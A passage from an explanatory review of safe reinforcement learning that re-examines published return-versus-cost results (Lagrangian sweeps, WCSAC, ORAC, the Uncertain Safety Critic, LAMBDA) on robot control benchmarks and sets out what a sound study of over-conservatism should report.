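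Yang and colleagues address this with a second policy that deliberately seeks violations while staying close to the first. It collects half the data whenever more than 95 per cent of recent states look safe. In the Safety-Gymnasium tests, they report the fewest violations of any method and returns close to the best. On a physical robot, however, the second policy would cause accidents.

An agent can also learn more from the violations it has already recorded. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) stores safe and unsafe experience separately and controls how much of each the critic trains on, so rare violations still affect its training even when safe steps number in the thousands. The critic still has no examples of hazards the agent has never encountered.

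Protection against unknown hazards requires some pessimism about anything unfamiliar. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* warns that learned safety filters can confidently classify dangerous new situations as safe. Its filter treats epistemic uncertainty above a threshold as a possible hazard, and sets that threshold by conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses separate data to control the filter's error rate. Such a filter can stop a robot before its first accident, but may also stop it after a harmless change in lighting.

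## What return-versus-violation results show

Researchers usually support a new safe RL method with a plot of return against cost, in which each dot is a trained policy. A policy is on the Pareto frontier if no other policy has both higher return and lower cost. Suppose policy A has a return of 20 and a cost of 24, B has a return of 18 and a cost of 10, and C has a return of 15 and a cost of 12. A and B are on the frontier, but C is not, because B has a higher return and a lower cost.

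The slope of the frontier is the return an agent gives up for each unit of cost it avoids. Moving from A to B lowers return by 2 and cost by 14, or about 0.14 units of return per unit of cost. If the cost limit is 25, an agent that settles on B loses 2 units of return by staying further below the limit than it has to. An agent that settles on C loses 5, and at least 3 of that is unrelated to the limit, since B has lower cost and higher return than C.

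### Sweeps and single points

To measure a tradeoff, researchers have to train one method many times, changing only how cautious it is (for example, by varying κ, λ or the cost limit), and plot the results as a curve. Many papers instead plot one point per method, at whatever settings its developers chose. These plots rank the tuned agents but don't show what return one method would get at another's cost. If one method gets a return of 20 at a cost of 10 and another gets 23 at a cost of 24, the first might have reached 25 at that higher cost with a looser setting.

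Averages over several tasks can also mislead. Yarden As and colleagues divide each agent's return by that of an unconstrained PPO agent and average the results over six Safety Gym tasks. Their method, LAMBDA, scores 1.53 and CPO scores 0.70. But LAMBDA's average is high largely because it scores 5.40 on one task, DoggoGoal1, which uses a four-legged robot. Over the other five tasks, LAMBDA averages 0.75 and CPO 0.98. CPO broke the cost limit on all six tasks, so it is still the less safe agent. The summary also counts the cost of every compliant policy as zero, so it doesn't show how much of the budget went unused.

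The cost axis can also show either the final policy's cost or the cost incurred during training. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, averages the final policy's cost over 128 evaluation episodes and counts the policy as safe if the result is below 25. This measure is enough for an agent that trains in a simulator, but not for a robot that learns among people. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) reports test cost and training cost separately.

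An agent can mix two policies by flipping a weighted coin before each episode, so the true return-versus-violation frontier never falls below a straight line between two achievable points. If a measured curve does fall below such a line, better policies exist that training failed to find.

### What the cost limit itself costs

Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) ran the most thorough sweep of λ in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They trained PPO with 25 fixed values of λ, from 0.1 to 10, on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, using ten seeds of 35 million steps for each setting. They rescaled the updates so that λ = 1 gives reward and cost equal weight on every task, and they measured return and cost over the last 5 per cent of training. None of these agents had an uncertainty penalty, so the curves estimate the return lost to the cost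 limit alone. Any return lost to pessimism has to be judged against that baseline.

The shape of the return-versus-cost curve varies by task. On PointCircle1, return rises steeply with cost up to about 20, then barely increases. On PointButton1, the slope is roughly constant. On the hopping robot's speed task, the curve is steep below a cost of 25, flatter up to about 300, and steep again above that. The curve of best achievable return cannot get steeper as the permitted cost rises, so at least part of the hopper's curve must lie below it, unless noise or smoothing produced the bend.

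Spoor and colleagues also trained agents that adjust λ during training, under two cost limits per task. The table gives the results for the ordinary gradient update.

| Task | Limits | Return, loose limit | Return, strict limit | Cost, loose limit | Cost, strict limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle1 | 25 and 10 | 41.8 | 42.4 | 19.9 | 9.6 |
| PointGoal1 | 25 and 10 | 22.8 | 6.6 | 25.5 | 9.1 |
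| PointButton1 | 25 and 10 | 5.6 | 0.5 | 26.7 | 7.8 |
| PointPush1 | 25 and 10 | 4.4 | 0.6 | 25.4 | 8.9 |
| Hopper | 400 and 25 | 1,683 | 1,683 | 357.8 | 24.5 |
| Walker2d | 400 and 25 | 3,400 | 3,128 | 381.7 | 22.6 |
| HalfCheetah | 400 and 25 | 2,940 | 2,746 | 315.4 | 22.3 |
| Ant | 400 and 25 | 2,727 | 3,387 | 323.5 | 27.8 |

On PointGoal1, return fell by about one unit for each unit by which the agent reduced its cost. An agent that left 10 units of its cost budget unused would lose nearly half its return there, but none on PointCircle1. Unused budget therefore indicates over-conservatism only where incurring more cost would increase return.

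These returns are below the best possible. The Ant agents earned more under the strict limit than under the loose one, although any policy that satisfies the strict limit also satisfies the loose one. Their return under the loose limit was therefore at least 660 below that of a permitted policy. On PointGoal1, an agent that ran the loose-limit policy in a randomly chosen 35.5 per cent of episodes and stood still in the rest would have a cost of 9.1 and a return of about 8.1, slightly more than the 6.6 that the strict-limit agents earned. That difference is within the noise, but LAMBDA earned 18.8 at a cost of 11.2 on the older Safety Gym version of this task. Much of the apparent loss of return under a strict limit on PointGoal1 may therefore come from how PPO learns. Preliminary tests by Spoor and colleagues with SAC also gave differently shaped curves.

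The ranking of methods also depends on the limit. On PointButton1 with a limit of 10, the gradient update stayed within the limit, while a PID-style update exceeded it with a cost of 15.6. With a limit of 25, the PID-style update stayed within it, at 24.9, and the gradient update went slightly over. Spoor and colleagues recommend testing at several limits, chosen from both steep and flat parts of the curve. For PointGoal1, they suggest 15 and 40.

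No single λ suited every task in other sweeps either. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studies agents that adapt from recent experience without changing their weights, tested eight fixed values of λ from 0.3 to 1,000. The largest value that kept return above 75 per cent of its unconstrained level was 1 in a simple navigation task called DarkRoom, 10 in CarGoal and HalfCheetah, and 30 in PointGoal and Ant. Every value tested, even 0.3, clearly reduced return in CarGoal, while a value of 10 did not clearly reduce it in Ant.

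*HASARD* (2025), a benchmark in which agents see through a first-person camera, tested fixed cost weights between 0.1 and 2. Lower cost generally meant lower reward, and the results were highly sensitive to the weight. Yet on one task, an agent with an arbitrarily chosen weight of 1 had almost no cost and the highest reward of any method that met the cost limit.

### Where caution becomes expensive

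McCarthy and colleagues varied how strongly their agents avoid risk on PointButton1, where a robot must press the correct button and avoid fixed and moving obstacles. They shortened episodes to 400 steps and set the cost limit at 10. As in the maze, SAC-Lagrangian limits average cost, while WCSAC and ORAC limit CVaR, here the average cost over the worst half or worst quarter of outcomes. They trained each agent with ten seeds and ran 100 test episodes per seed.

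| Agent | Return | Mean cost | CVaR, worst half | CVaR, worst quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | 14.6 ± 4.7 | 19.7 ± 4.3 | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| WCSAC, worst half | 14.2 ± 3.5 | 6.7 ± 2.4 | 11.9 | 16.5 |
| WCSAC, worst quarter | 10.1 ± 3.7 | 4.7 ± 1.1 | 8.3 | 11.4 |
| ORAC, worst half | 13.9 ± 2.7 | 5.4 ± 2.1 | 9.6 | 13.2 |
| ORAC, worst quarter | 11.2 ± 3.1 | 4.7 ± 1.8 | 8.7 | 12.7 |

Switching from SAC-Lagrangian to the milder version of WCSAC cut mean cost by 13 units and return by only 0.4. Switching from the milder to the stricter version cut cost by another 2 units and return by 4.1. The second step lost nearly 70 times as much return per unit of cost removed. The pattern on PointGoal1 is similar but weaker. Cutting the first 10.5 units of cost lowered return by 1.3, and cutting the next 1.1 units lowered it by another 1.7.

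The bend is probably real, but its steepness is very uncertain. If the spreads are standard deviations across seeds, the standard errors are about 1.6 for the loss of 4.1 and about 1.9 for the loss of 0.4. SAC-Lagrangian is also a different algorithm from WCSAC, so the only sweep is the two-point comparison between the two versions of WCSAC.

Mean cost makes these agents look more over-cautious than they were. The stricter WCSAC and ORAC agents had a mean cost of 4.7, less than half the limit. But they were trained to keep the average cost over their worst quarter of outcomes within the limit, and those averages exceeded it, at 11.4 and 12.7 respectively. The experiment varied aversion to aleatoric risk, so it does not show whether an uncertainty penalty would produce a similar bend.

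The table gives only weak support for ORAC over WCSAC. In the stricter setting, McCarthy and colleagues describe ORAC's return as significantly higher, but the difference of 1.1 is smaller than its standard error of 1.5. In the milder setting, ORAC's return was 0.3 lower and its cost was 1.3 lower. ORAC also met the CVaR limit there, while WCSAC narrowly exceeded it.

The evidence for ORAC is stronger in CityLearn, a simulation of a building's energy supply. The agent tries to reduce the building's demand on the electricity grid while keeping its temperature comfortable, and it must store energy for random power cuts. Each episode covers a month in 720 steps, and the cost limit is also 720. For WCSAC and ORAC, this limit applies to the worst 5 per cent of outcomes.

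| Agent | Return | Mean cost | CVaR, worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | −605.9 ± 8.3 | 772.6 ± 15.2 | 861.2 ± 27.0 |
| WCSAC | −1,417.6 ± 118.9 | 623.3 ± 39.1 | 699.7 ± 38.7 |
| ORAC | −1,299.3 ± 57.4 | 629.6 ± 17.6 | 702.8 ± 25.9 |

WCSAC's return was 812 lower than that of SAC-Lagrangian, which exceeded even the looser limit on average cost. ORAC's return was 118 higher than WCSAC's, a difference of nearly three standard errors, and it still met the stricter limit. Over-conservatism therefore accounts for at least about 118 of WCSAC's lost return. It is unknown how much of the remaining 694 must be given up to meet the limit. ORAC also had the fewest temperature violations during power cuts.

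### Whether the Uncertain Safety Critic breaks the tradeoff

Bethell and colleagues say that their critic cuts violations by about 40 per cent while maintaining or raising reward, "breaking the prevailing trade-off between safety and performance". The table shows their results on the two button tasks, where the cost limit is 5. The training figures are averages over five runs, and the deployment figures over ten.

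| Task and method | Training return | Training cost | Deployment return | Deployment cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarButton1, no safety mechanism | 6.20 | 9.50 | 5.36 | 71.4 |
| CarButton1, conservative critic | 5.48 | 5.57 | 3.96 | 7.9 |
| CarButton1, Uncertain Safety Critic | 6.38 | 6.02 | 6.41 | 15.9 |
| CarButton2, no safety mechanism | 7.51 | 10.30 | 9.09 | 31.3 |
| CarButton2, conservative critic | 6.45 | 6.49 | 6.33 | 14.1 |
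| CarButton2, Uncertain Safety Critic | 7.69 | 6.32 | 8.51 | 13.6 |

The reduction of about 40 per cent on CarButton1 is more precisely 37 per cent, from a training cost of 9.50 for an agent with no safety mechanism to 6.02 for the Uncertain Safety Critic. The conservative critic's training cost was lower, at 5.57, and both critics exceeded the limit. In deployment, the Uncertain Safety Critic had a return 2.45 higher than the conservative critic's and twice the cost. On this task, the two agents could be at different points on the same frontier between return and cost.

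The results on CarButton2 and CarGoal2 are more favourable to the Uncertain Safety Critic. On CarButton2, it had higher return and slightly lower cost than the conservative critic in both training and deployment. On CarGoal2, its deployment cost was 20.3 against the conservative critic's 27.0, with nearly equal return. But ten runs are too few to compare costs that vary this much. On CarButton1, for example, the difference of 8 in deployment cost has a standard error of about 10.

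In CarGoal1, an extreme case, the deployment costs were 0.70 ± 2.10 for the Uncertain Safety Critic and 2.00 ± 6.00 for the conservative critic. For ten non-negative numbers, the standard deviation can be three times the mean only if nine of them are zero. Each method therefore had nine runs with no cost and one run with a cost, which was 7 for the Uncertain Safety Critic and 20 for the conservative critic, so the difference in safety comes entirely from those two runs.

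The deployment costs may also be on a different scale from the limit. Bethell and colleagues state that each contact with a hazard costs 0.2, but every average deployment cost on the car tasks is a multiple of 0.1. Whole-number counts averaged over ten runs would produce this pattern, while costs of 0.2 per contact rarely would. If the deployment figures count each contact as 1, the 15.9 and 7.9 on CarButton1 are equivalent to 3.2 and 1.6, and both agents were within the limit on average. The comparison between the critics would stay the same.

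The plot behind the claim has one dot per method and task. Showing that a method improves the tradeoff requires a curve for each method, with one above the other. Mani and colleagues came closer to this by training PID-Lagrangian agents with and without SHAPO at several starting values of λ. They found that SHAPO moved the frontier outwards every time. A similar test of the Uncertain Safety Critic would vary the cost limit for both critics and check whether the conservative critic can reach a return of 6.4 on CarButton1 at a deployment cost of 15.9 or less.

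### When caution costs no return

Some tasks may have no tradeoff between return and safety. On three Safety Gym tasks (PointGoal1, CarGoal1 and PointButton1), As and colleagues found that LAMBDA earned as much return as an unsafe version that ignored cost. Its final policies on those tasks also met the cost limit of 25.

The comparison with the unsafe version is more informative when that version had learned the task well. LAMBDA earned 108 per cent of an unconstrained PPO agent's return on PointGoal1 and 128 per cent on CarGoal1, so the unsafe version was a demanding standard on those tasks. On PointButton1, LAMBDA earned only 29 per cent. Both versions were far from the best known return there, and a cost that would restrict a better agent might not yet have restricted them.

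| Task | Return | Final cost | Unused budget | Training cost per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 18.8 | 11.2 | 55% | 34 |
| PointGoal2 | 13.3 | 9.1 | 64% | 43 |
| CarGoal1 | 16.7 | 23.1 | 8% | 36 |
| PointPush1 | 0.3 | 21.4 | 14% | 17 |
| PointButton1 | 5.4 | 21.7 | 13% | 38 |
| DoggoGoal1 | 5.9 | 11.4 | 54% | 46 |

On DoggoGoal1 and PointGoal2, LAMBDA earned less than the unsafe version, although As and colleagues describe the two as similar on PointGoal2. LAMBDA left more than half its budget unused on both tasks, so some of the lost return may have been avoidable. But it left just as much unused on PointGoal1, where it lost no return. On PointPush1, neither version learned to push the box to the goal, because the box hid the goal from the camera. When As and colleagues made the box partly transparent, LAMBDA solved the task safely.

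The final costs overstate safety. Every final policy met the limit, but on five of the six tasks the average cost over training was well above 25 per 1,000 steps. LAMBDA's caution preserved final return but did not keep the agent safe while it learned. ActSafe had lower costs, with slightly lower return.

The comparison also does not isolate pessimism, because the unsafe version drops the limit, the multiplier and the pessimistic estimate all at once. In another test, As and colleagues kept the limit but averaged the predictions of five sampled models, instead of taking the highest return and the highest cost. This version was less safe, generally had lower returns and failed on PointButton1. But it lacked LAMBDA's optimism about reward as well as its pessimism about cost, and the missing optimism could explain the lower returns. Testing an agent that kept the optimism and averaged only the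 cost predictions would separate the two effects.

### Sweeps of pessimism itself

Far fewer studies vary the uncertainty penalty than vary λ. Ma and colleagues tested fixed values of κ, with results ranging from no protection to a frozen robot. Wendl and colleagues varied SOOPER's penalty weight and found that higher weights met the constraint more reliably but earned somewhat less return.

McCarthy and colleagues varied the opposite setting, the number of standard deviations that ORAC subtracts from predicted cost while it explores. They ran the test on PointButton1 with the milder form of risk aversion.

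| Standard deviations subtracted | Seeds | Return | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 14.0 ± 2.2 | 7.8 ± 2.4 |
| 1 | 10 | 13.9 ± 2.7 | 5.4 ± 2.1 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 13.8 ± 2.6 | 5.9 ± 3.9 |

Return hardly changed across the three optimism settings, and the agent least optimistic about cost had the highest cost. McCarthy and colleagues suggest that enough optimism leads the agent to gather experience that improves its cost estimates. The pattern could also be chance, since two of the three settings had only four seeds. The optimism setting changes only which data the agent collects, so the flat returns do not show that pessimism in the training objective would have as little effect on return.

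### What a sound report needs

A study of over-conservatism should sweep κ, including κ = 0, while holding the learning algorithm and the cost limit fixed. It should repeat the sweep at a second cost limit, because a penalty that barely reduces return where the frontier is flat may reduce it sharply where the frontier is steep. The compute required need not be prohibitive. A run in Spoor and colleagues' study took about 23 processor core-hours, so five values of κ with ten seeds each would take about 1,150 core-hours per task and limit.

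Experiments should use more seeds when the effect they are testing for is smaller. Given the spreads on PointButton1, about 12 seeds per setting give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 4.1 in return, but detecting the difference of 1.1 between ORAC and WCSAC would take about 150. The share of seeds that meet the cost limit of 25 also matters, because nearly half the trained agents can exceed the limit even when the average cost is just under it.

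For each setting, the report should give the number of violating episodes throughout training, including any warm-up, and the budget that the final policy leaves unused. An agent can do well on one measure and badly on the other. On CarGoal1, LAMBDA's final policy used 92 per cent of the budget, but its average cost during training exceeded the limit.

Visit counts are the rarest of these measurements and the only direct evidence on whether pessimism is self-perpetuating. If an agent avoids a route after hundreds of visits with high recorded cost, the cost limit probably requires the detour. If it has visited the route only twice and still predicts a high cost, the estimate may be wrong. McCarthy and colleagues suspected this of the agents that got stuck in their maze. In continuous environments, researchers can divide the floor into cells and compare the number of visits, predicted cost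 and true cost in each. In a simulator, they can measure the true cost by placing the robot in the cells it avoids.
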